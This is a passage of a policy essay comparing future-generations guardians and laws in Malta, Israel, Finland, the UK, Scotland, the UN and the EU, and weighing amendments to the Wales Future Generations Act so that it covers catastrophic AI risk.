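Malta's *Sustainable Development Act* (2012) is much broader. It uses the Brundtland definition almost word for word, so it allows as wide a reading of future people's needs as the Welsh text does. It creates a Guardian of Future Generations, a commission of five people who must meet at least once a quarter. The prime minister appoints the chair. The other four must bring knowledge of voluntary organisations, business, social affairs and the environment, but no member is required to know about technology.

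The Guardian may audit whole sectors, propose actions to government bodies, and ask them for data on any topic that could bear on sustainable development. Walker can demand information only during a formal review, whereas the Guardian could ask at any time which frontier models Maltese hospitals use. The hospitals probably would not have to answer, because the Act obliges public bodies to respond to the "competent authority" but not to the Guardian. The competent authority is the prime minister's office unless the prime minister designates another body.

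The same authority has the task best suited to AI. It must identify trends that could lead to "unsustainable development outcomes" and that current plans will not reverse, and recommend how to reverse them. The AI Security Institute measured a weakening of monitorability that looks like such a trend. But the authority takes its policy direction from the prime minister, so it is unlikely to embarrass the government by pointing out such a trend.

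The Guardian of Future Generations has chosen to work mainly on towns. According to its website, it bases its plans for 2023 to 2026 on the UN goal for sustainable cities, with priorities such as reusing old buildings and designing better pavements. In one project, more than 200 people in Żurrieq, Safi and Kirkop helped plan safer and greener public spaces. Another asks older people to photograph their neighbourhoods and imagine new street furniture. AI is not among the listed priorities or projects.

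As in Hungary, Malta's general ombudsman has taken up AI as a question about work. The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Malta's *Ombudsman addresses European Roundtable on AI and Human Rights* (2025) describes a speech by Judge Joseph Zammit McKeon to employers and trade unionists at an event on AI in the workplace. An ombudsman hears complaints from living people, so a worker can complain about unfair treatment by software, but nobody can yet complain about harm from a loss of control over AI in, say, 2040.

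### A guardian with technology on the list

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed the law for its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. According to the commission's English translation, the law covers issues that may have "significant consequences for future generations" in twelve fields, including science, technology, natural resources, health, demography and justice. A parliamentary committee could add more. Because science and technology were listed, frontier AI would have been within the commission's remit without any argument about the meaning of well-being.

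Shlomo Shoham, who had been legal adviser to a Knesset committee, led the commission. Parliamentary staff sent him every bill. If he thought a bill mattered to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to its debates and give him "reasonable time" to collect data and prepare an opinion. The Knesset then received a summary of his opinion along with the bill.

The right to reasonable time turned out to be Shoham's strongest power. Krajnyák explains that he claimed it even when the law required the Knesset to decide by a fixed date, which gave him something close to a veto. A committee with a Friday deadline may drop a clause rather than wait three weeks for an opinion on it.

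Suppose the commission still existed, and the government introduced a bill to give tax relief to a company training frontier models in Haifa. The guardian could ask for a month to study the bill and demand documents from the ministries involved. Ministers could withhold anything that might endanger state security or foreign relations, an exception that would probably cover much of AI policy. The company would owe the guardian no information unless the state had a part in running it. If the company needed no new law, the guardian would have no bill to delay. The guardian could also delay a bill that required safety tests, so delay helps future generations only when the proposed law is worse for them than the existing one.

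In practice, Shoham used his broad remit mostly for the environment. Of the nine projects highlighted in the commission's description of its work, six are environmental, including projects on the Mediterranean coast, sea pollution and tunnels as a substitute for roads. One is about planning and one about pensions. The only project on science and technology was his support for a national council for civil research and development, which would advise the government on strategy with future trends in mind. That project dealt with how Israel should organise research, not with whether any of the research was dangerous.

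The Israeli law provided better for expertise than the Welsh one. The guardian needed a degree and at least five years' experience in one of the listed fields, so a computer scientist could have held the post. The chair of the Knesset's science and technology committee helped choose candidates. Shoham also planned a council of scientists and other public figures, with expert sub-committees for each field.

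He left in 2006, long before frontier AI existed, and Krajnyák says the Knesset abolished the commission the next year. FDSD, a British foundation for democracy and sustainable development, says this was because of the cost and because members felt the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

Finland offers a more recent test of whether including technology in a mandate helps. Its parliament's 17-member Committee for the Future, which Krajnyák describes as a think tank on the future, science and technology, has existed since 1993. In April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, the committee held a hearing with OpenAI's GPT-3 as a witness during its work on the UN development goals. This was unusually early for politicians to take an interest in large language models, but the committee wanted to find out what the model could contribute, and it has no power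 over companies.

### Lord Bird's bill and unlikely disasters

John Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, came closest to writing a future-generations law with catastrophe in mind. He told the House of Lords that his bill "started very much as an imitation" of the Wales Act (Parallel Parliament, *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Debate*, 2022). Much of the UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, as he introduced it in May 2021, repeats the Welsh text, including the words "seeks to ensure".

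Bird departed from his Welsh model in his treatment of risk. He added the need to "forecast and manage emerging risks" to the Welsh ways of working, and asked for predictions of "possible" trends, where Welsh ministers must publish predictions of "likely" ones. Clause 16 would also have required the UK Government to assess risks for at least the next 25 years, including "high-impact, low-probability risks", global risks, and risks that might emerge or grow. Each department would have had to explain how it planned to prevent, manage and prepare for the consequences.

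Catastrophic AI risk fits that description so well that a minister would have found it hard to leave out. The clause does not name AI, and the expert bodies whose advice ministers would have had to consider dealt only with climate and biodiversity. But Bird clearly meant it to cover more than the environment. In *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Explanatory Notes*, Bird (2021) says this part aims to improve the country's "preparedness for existential risk", and complains that the government's National Risk Register covered only the next two years.

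The bill would also have bound the departments that make decisions about frontier AI, including the one that now runs the AI Security Institute. If the 25-year assessment had warned about loss of control, that department would have had to explain how its next published objectives took account of the warning. If it adopted an objective on testing models, it would have had to meet that objective, whereas the Wales Act requires only that bodies take all reasonable steps. If a department failed, anyone could have sued it within a year, and a court could have ordered it to act or fined it.

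This scheme had some large gaps. The clause that let people sue over a department's own objectives did not let them sue over a poor risk assessment, so a department could have avoided such suits over AI by setting no objective on it. Ministers could omit from the risk assessment anything whose publication would harm national security, and could skip the bill's impact assessment for any policy meant to safeguard national security. Since the government treats the misuse of frontier models largely as a security matter, the published risk assessment might have contained little about it.

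The bill would also have done little about AI companies. The long title of Bird's first version included a requirement for companies to consider how their activities affect the UK's well-being (UK Parliament, 2020), but the 2021 title does not. Under the later version, a private company counted as a public body only when it carried out public functions, such as running government property. A developer that ran a benefits service for the government might have had duties in that work, but it would have had none when deciding whether to release its next model.

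The bill reached its third reading in the Lords in February 2022 but never became law. Parallel Parliament lists a later version, from the 2022-23 session, as no longer active. The government still discussed AI as a long-term risk in the 2023 National Risk Register. That is less than clause 16 would have required, because the government can describe a danger in a register without committing any department to a plan.

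### Scotland does without a commissioner

In March 2025 Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a bill with a milder duty than the Welsh one. Under the Scottish Parliament's *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025), public bodies would have had to take account of the need to promote well-being and sustainable development. A Future Generations Commissioner would have promoted both and published guidance. The official summary doesn't suggest that Boyack had AI in mind. A Scottish commissioner would have faced much the same limits as Walker, since national security and product safety are reserved to Westminster in Scotland too.

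A Scottish Parliament committee completed its *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* in December 2025. According to the Scottish Parliament, members rejected the bill's general principles early in 2026 by 91 votes to 25, with 13 not voting. NEN's *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill* reports that the governing Scottish National Party (SNP) opposed the bill despite having promised such a law in its manifesto. The SNP had won 64 seats at the previous election, so at least 27 of the votes against must have come from other parties.

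Scotland has no future-generations law or commissioner, yet it has come close to Walker's position, with the SNP backing a temporary ban on AI data centres. This makes it harder to credit the Wales Act with the Welsh call for a pause. People who live near a proposed data centre will object to the noise and the strain on the grid with or without such a law.

### International promises

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist". This excludes the living children whom the Welsh Government's guidance includes, which makes human extinction harder to deal with.

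An earlier United Nations draft of the declaration called for "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" technology, but mainly as a way to include more people in the digital economy. In the adopted version, countries also undertake to reduce the risks of new and emerging technologies through governance at every level. This commitment is more direct than anything in the Wales Act, but it creates no legal duty, and a government could claim to have met it by publishing a strategy.

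On the same day, the leaders adopted a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI in more detail. In it they agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it. Diplomats could therefore discuss AI at the UN without invoking future generations.

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of human rights experts adopted in February 2023, go further, perhaps because no government had to agree to them. Under them, a state violates future people's rights if it fails to regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research and activities that pose a substantial and foreseeable risk to those rights. Their examples are genetic engineering and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Training a frontier model would easily qualify too if the risk was foreseeable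 enough. A lawyer could cite the principles to a judge, but no court has to follow them.

The newest of these texts is the European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, from March 2026. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) calls it the Commission's first dedicated framework on sharing opportunities and burdens fairly between generations. It is a policy paper, so it commits the Commission to some tasks and encourages everyone else to act. The Good Lobby's *Europe's first Intergenerational Fairness Strategy falls short on action* (2026) praises its message but finds too little concrete content in it.

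The European Commission presents AI in the strategy mostly as an opportunity. It says AI should improve well-being and make Europe more competitive, provided that people of all ages have the skills and access to use it. Officials are helping to develop an AI tool for judging the long-term effects of policies. In a footnote, the Commission notes that a citizens' panel that advised on the strategy asked for boundaries on the use of AI to reduce potential risks. The Commission has also asked its ethics advisers for recommendations on AI and "Fair Digital Futures", but it does not discuss dangerous models or loss of control in the strategy.

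### Wording, power or priorities?

| Text | Wording closest to AI risk | Whom it binds | AI by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, Article P and the 2011 Act | Natural resources, biodiversity, cultural artefacts | The state and "everyone" | Chief ombudsman spoke about AI at work |
| Malta, 2012 Act | The needs of future generations | Government bodies | General ombudsman spoke about AI at work |
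| Israel, 2001 law | "Science" and "technology" | Knesset committees, and public bodies asked for information | Office closed too early |
| Lord Bird's bill | "High-impact, low-probability risks" | UK departments and others with public functions | Never became law |
| Boyack's bill | Well-being and sustainable development | Scottish public bodies | Rejected |
| UN declaration | Risks of new and emerging technologies | Nobody, legally | AI mostly in a separate agreement |
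| Maastricht Principles | Risky research and activities | Nobody, legally | No office to apply them |
| EU strategy | AI skills, access and ethics | Nobody, legally | Ethics advice requested |

Naming technology in a mandate seems to matter less than one might expect. Shoham's mandate listed it, but he worked on beaches and tunnels. Precise wording can exclude a subject, as Article P excludes most of catastrophic AI risk. It might also force officials to address a subject if it requires someone to publish an assessment of a whole class of danger, as Bird's bill would have, but this is a guess because no country passed that bill. Under a broad text like the Maltese or Welsh one, the people in office decide which subjects to take up.

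Guardians with the power to stop or delay things have not kept it for long, though there are only two cases. Israel's had it for about five years before the Knesset abolished the post, and Hungary's lost the right to go to court after about four. Their powers may not be the only reason, since the Israeli office was expensive and Hungary was merging all its ombudsmen at the time. Still, a parliament can abolish a guardian it created, and it would have a strong motive if the guardian held up billions of pounds of AI investment. Malta's Guardian, which cannot stop anything, has been in the law since 2012.

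Priorities explain more of the difference between today's offices. Walker has published a finding and a recommendation on AI, while the Maltese Guardian, under a similar definition of sustainable development, has concentrated on streets and public spaces. But even if an office-holder made frontier AI the top priority, the people they wrote to would have no duty to reply.

Whether a law reaches AI risk depends on whom it binds, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds frontier developers. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Its preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons and failures of control. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act is mainly a law on product safety and fundamental rights, and the strategy on fairness between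 generations cites it in a footnote. It applies in Hungary and Malta, so people there have more legal protection from dangerous frontier models than people in Wales, but none of that protection comes from a guardian of future generations.

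## Would changing the Act bring AI risk within its reach?

Wales may soon have a chance to rewrite its Act. Derek Walker made a review of the Act the first recommendation in his Future Generations Report of April 2025, a Senedd committee called for one in March 2026, and Plaid Cymru promised one before it came first in that May's election. None of them did so because of AI, but a review could lead to changes in the Act's goals, its duties and the commissioner's powers. People who want the law to deal with dangerous AI models may not get a better chance this decade.

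### How far the review has got

According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee found that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of the long term, and that the Act lacks the power to hold them to account. The committee asked the next government to decide what to change in law, policy and guidance, send draft findings to the Senedd by June 2027, and put the changes into effect before the 2030 election. Its report does not mention AI. The committee formally endorsed five of Walker's 50 recommendations, such as those on budgets and spending on prevention, but not the one asking for a commission on AI.

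Labour ministers had been in no hurry to review the Act. Hutt (2025) recognised the call for an evaluation, but wanted to see a report on its first stage and the committee's findings. The Welsh Government's formal answer to Walker's request for a review, "Considering positively for the future", contained no commitment.

Plaid Cymru, now in government, says in *Focussing on our priorities* that Wales is rightly proud of the Act, but that public bodies have too often produced repetitive and overlapping plans under it rather than results that improve people's lives. Ministers who believe this will probably look for duties to remove, so a proposal to make every council write about AI would start at a disadvantage.

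In July 2026 the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales still listed the review among the party's manifesto commitments. The Welsh Government's plan for its first 100 days includes reviews of subjects such as university funding, Welsh benefits and NHS performance, but not of the Act. Ministers launched a four-year programme in September, and Mansfield (2026), in *Welsh Government sets out four-year plan*, names NHS waiting lists, the cost of living and better-paid jobs among its central commitments.

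A bill to amend the Act would also need votes from other parties. Plaid Cymru won 43 of the 96 seats, six short of a majority, and chose to govern as a minority (Markson, 2026). There is some reason for optimism, because the committee that asked for the review had members from four parties, and one of those members, Plaid's Sioned Williams, is now Deputy First Minister.

### What Walker wants to change

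Walker's evidence, as the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reports it, is mostly about making the Act easier to run. He wanted ministers to impose a common framework on each sector, because public bodies now set and measure their objectives in so many ways that he finds it impossible to assess their progress. He also wanted the Act to cover more organisations, including Planning and Environment Decisions Wales, whose inspectors examine called-in planning applications like the one for the Llanrumney data centre.

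He seems to have wanted both to keep the Act's cooperative approach and to strengthen its enforcement. He described the Act as a law that works through "positive behaviours, innovation and shared responsibility" and asked the committee to protect this. But according to the committee, he and the academic Luci Attala also suggested that the commissioner should be able to issue directives to public bodies that fail to comply.

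AI appears in none of these proposals. In recommendation 37 of his 2025 report, Walker proposed adding food and diets to the Act's duties, goals and indicators, and the Welsh Government replied that officials were open to working with him on it. His recommendation on AI in the same report would not have changed the Act.

The common framework could still help with AI. If all seven health boards had to set objectives in one format, ministers could include a question about how long each hospital could work without its computers, and the answers would be comparable.

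### Five possible amendments

The table compares five possible changes on the four questions about the law: whether it covers the harm, whom it binds, what power it gives, and whether the office has the knowledge to use that power.

| Change | Subject | Who is bound | Power | Knowledge | Could the Senedd pass it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name catastrophic risk in a goal | Removes most doubt | Welsh public bodies | No more than now | No more than now | Yes |
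| Require an assessment of the risk | Forces attention to it | Ministers and selected bodies | Auditors could check it | Some, from other people's research | Yes |
| Create a scientific panel | Unchanged | Nobody new | No more than now | Yes | Yes |
| Strengthen the commissioner's powers | Unchanged | Welsh public bodies | More, over those bodies | No more than now | Yes |
| Put safety duties on developers | Depends on the duty | Developers | Yes, with a regulator | Only with a specialist regulator | Mostly not |

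The resilience goal is the natural place to mention catastrophic risk, because its present wording may not cover anything beyond ecosystems. The Senedd could add that a resilient nation helps to prevent, and prepares for, unlikely but very severe disasters, including those caused by technology. Lord Bird's bill used similar language without naming AI. Leaving AI out seems wise, since a definition of frontier AI written in 2027 could be out of date before the amendment passed.

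Public bodies must set objectives designed to maximise their contribution to every goal. Under the new wording, a health board that had never considered a catastrophe would have to explain the omission to auditors. So would the National Library, although it is unclear what the library could be expected to do about a rogue AI model.

A more ambitious drafter might try to solve the puzzle about extinction by making the sustainable development principle protect the existence of future generations as well as their needs. But people could easily misread such a clause as a duty to encourage births, and the Senedd could then spend months debating that instead of AI. A reference to protecting people from catastrophe avoids this misreading.

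Amending the goals without adding AI also carries a small risk. If the Senedd added food by name after considering and rejecting AI, a lawyer for a reluctant public body could argue that the goals now name the subjects that deserve special attention and that AI is not one of them. The argument would be weak, because the goals would still refer to health and safety in general terms, but the current goals give no basis for it at all.

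### A duty to assess the danger

An assessment duty would do more than a new goal, because someone would have to publish an assessment by a deadline. The Senedd could require the Future Trends Report to cover "possible" as well as "likely" trends, and add a recent official assessment of AI risk to the sources that ministers must use. The Act already requires ministers to use a climate risk assessment written by others, so they likewise would not need their own AI scientists.

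Changing the Act could take years to affect how ministers report on AI risk. The next Future Trends Report is due by May 2027, before the review publishes its draft findings. If the Senedd changed the law just before the 2030 election, the first report under the new rules might not appear until 2031. AI could change a great deal in the more than four years until then, given that ChatGPT did not exist four and a half years ago. The present Act already allows ministers to include AI risk in the 2027 report, and they would do so if they took the danger seriously.

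The duty could also cover well-being objectives if the Senedd confined it to organisations whose failure would endanger life, such as health boards and fire services. The Senedd could require each one to state which of its services depend on AI, how long they could run without it, and when staff last practised running them that way. An auditor can check whether a hospital held an exercise in March much more easily than whether it "took account of" catastrophic risk.

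### Advisers and stronger powers

A statutory panel of scientific advisers would give the office the knowledge it lacks. Six specialists meeting four times a year at £500 a day would cost £12,000 a year in fees. They could read each new report from the AI Security Institute and tell Walker which findings mattered for Welsh hospitals or water supplies, though they would have no right to examine unreleased models. Ministers can already appoint experts to the commissioner's advisory panel, so the main benefit of a statutory panel is that a later minister could not quietly let it lapse.

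The reform people most often ask for is stronger powers, but for AI these could make the lack of knowledge more serious. The health board whose AI agent manages its waiting lists can currently respond to Walker's recommendation about supervising the agent by explaining why it prefers a different check. If he could issue directives, the board would have to do as he said, and he could overrule doctors and managers on a technical matter that nobody in his office is trained to judge.

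The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee rejected anything so strong because it thought too much enforcement might damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies. It proposed instead that ministers consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges to decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. This would help with the cost of a challenge and with finding a claimant. But judges would still ask whether the public body had done what the Act requires, and a health board that had weighed the long term before buying its AI agent would probably win. The Act would also need to place a stricter duty on public bodies for the commissioner to enforce.

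Sophie Howe made a narrower proposal, which would let commissioners apply to the courts when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. A judge could easily decide, for example, whether a health board had handed over its risk assessment. This power would give Walker better evidence about how Welsh services use AI, though not about the models themselves.

The Auditor General's office made the most useful suggestion for AI, which has had little attention. It proposed making the commissioner, rather than the Welsh Ministers, responsible for issuing statutory guidance. Public bodies must take this guidance into account, and the lawyer Caer Smyth told the committee that the courts could probably enforce that duty. Walker's advice doesn't have that force now. With the change, he could publish a few pages on buying and supervising AI agents, and a board that ignored them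 would be taking a legal risk.

### Why developers would stay outside

None of these reforms would affect a frontier developer unless it sold something to a Welsh public body. Ministers can add organisations to the Act's list, but they consider an organisation's public funding, its effect on well-being, whether its functions are strategic and whether the Auditor General can audit it. A company training models in California might pass the test on well-being, because its models could do serious harm, but it would fail the others.

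A separate Welsh law on AI safety would be restricted by the reserved matters, which include product safety and national security. Welsh law can bind private companies in other fields. For example, the Welsh Government has begun work on extending Welsh language standards to businesses including banks and supermarkets, but the Senedd's wide powers over the language do not cover AI safety.

The Welsh Government also wants a new Wales Bill from Westminster, which could in principle move more powers to Cardiff. The powers it names in its 100-day plan include welfare and rail, but not AI. The UK Parliament could bind companies across Britain, but an Act on frontier AI would be a simpler way to do this than amending a Welsh law on sustainable development.

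### Proposals that start from catastrophe

In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2018), Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan treat catastrophic risks, particularly those from new technology, as a problem of justice between generations. They then study institutions for future people in Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales to find out why some succeed and others fail, and draw lessons for England. Their work helped to bring about an all-party group for future generations in the UK Parliament. Such a group has no legal powers, but it can invite an AI researcher to speak to politicians without waiting for a change in the law.

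Walker wants something similar in Cardiff. In May 2026 he asked the new Senedd to set up a cross-party group and a Committee for the Future, Wales 247 reported. The committee would be more valuable for AI than the group, because it could question Welsh ministers in public about their plans for data centres and what they would do if a widely used model failed.

Tyler John and William MacAskill propose larger changes in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). They argue that governments neglect the distant future because they know too little about it, politicians have little incentive to care, and political institutions reward quick results. They suggest research institutes inside government, "posterity impact assessments" of new policies, citizens' assemblies that speak for future people, and a legislative chamber for future generations. Hwb Dyfodol is a modest Welsh version of the research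 institute. An impact assessment for AI would resemble the assessment duty described above, but John and MacAskill are writing about national governments, which can act on an assessment by changing what developers do.

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2025), Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett distinguish reforms aimed at a particular long-term problem from those that improve institutions more broadly. The Wales Act is a broad reform, and a clause on AI would make it a little more targeted. Targeting makes sense for a danger that may arrive within a few years, but it works best when the duty falls on the people who control the danger, which is hard to achieve in Wales.

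### Workload, consent and empty promises

The commissioner's office is already small for its job. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that a body with £1.6 million a year was trying to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Senedd terms have also shortened from five years to four, so the commissioner must write the statutory report more often. Councils are tired of paperwork too. The Vale of Glamorgan council complained that preparing its local assessment and plan takes nearly half of each five-year cycle.

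This is a good argument against making every public body write about AI catastrophes, but a much weaker one against a single duty on ministers and a short list of health and emergency services. It would be weaker still if the Senedd removed some overlapping plans in the same bill and paid for the extra work. The committee also wants the Senedd, rather than ministers, to appoint and fund the next commissioner. That could matter for AI, since the commissioner may need to criticise ministers who are trying to attract AI companies.

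Another worry is that the public might not consent to extending the Act to rogue AI. The Act's goals grew out of a national conversation in which technology was not one of the main themes, and many people might feel that politicians had taken over their law. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a related point about the whole field in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars has had too much influence over how people think about existential risk, and that the public should have more say.

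A public consultation could help decide whether the Act should cover frontier AI. In *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter*, the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales welcomed the committee's support for involving communities, and Walker has called for a repeat of The Wales We Want that looks ahead to 2100. Walker's proposal is better than the committee's because he wants the public dialogue to be part of the review. The committee would let the conversation finish as late as the end of 2029, more than two years after the review's draft findings, and by then ministers might already have written the amendments.

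An open conversation may also be the wrong way to discuss frontier AI, since it tends to attract people who already have views on the subject. A citizens' assembly, which John and MacAskill favour, might work better. Ministers could choose a hundred people by lot and give them several weekends to question developers, safety researchers and sceptics. If the members then decided that Wales should spend its money on flood defences rather than AI risk, ministers would have good reason to listen.

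The most serious objection is that a new duty might make people feel safer without protecting them. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the committee and a former counsel general, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The Institute of Welsh Affairs told the committee about "future-generations washing", in which organisations use the language of the Act while undermining it. A clause on catastrophic AI risk would be easy to use this way, because ministers could cite it in speeches about AI investment even if no developer had changed anything.

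Careful drafting can reduce that danger. A duty to run a hospital for three days without its computers, and to publish what went wrong, is hard to fake and would also be useful after an ordinary power cut. The clause should also be about preparing Wales for a catastrophe, so that fewer people mistake it for a law that controls frontier models, though some still would.

### The case for leaving the words alone

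Some of this could happen without an amendment. The present goals are broad enough for a health board to plan for an AI-enabled attack, and nothing in the Act stops the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales from talking about frontier AI. He called for a pause on AI data centres in November 2026 under the existing law, and he can already ask health boards how they would cope without their AI suppliers.

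The statutory guidance could also change quickly, because ministers can revise it without a bill. A minority government would therefore not have to find six more votes. The committee already wants ministers to review the guidance, and several organisations asked for more practical examples. One could be a hospital that loses its AI agent.

Opponents of an amendment are probably right about the Act's subject matter, and a long fight over the wording of the resilience goal would be a poor use of a rare chance to legislate. Their case against the assessment duty is weaker. Ministers can issue guidance telling health boards to consider catastrophic risk, but they can also withdraw it when they prefer to focus on other priorities, such as jobs. A legal duty to assess the risk would apply even to a government that did not want to assess it.
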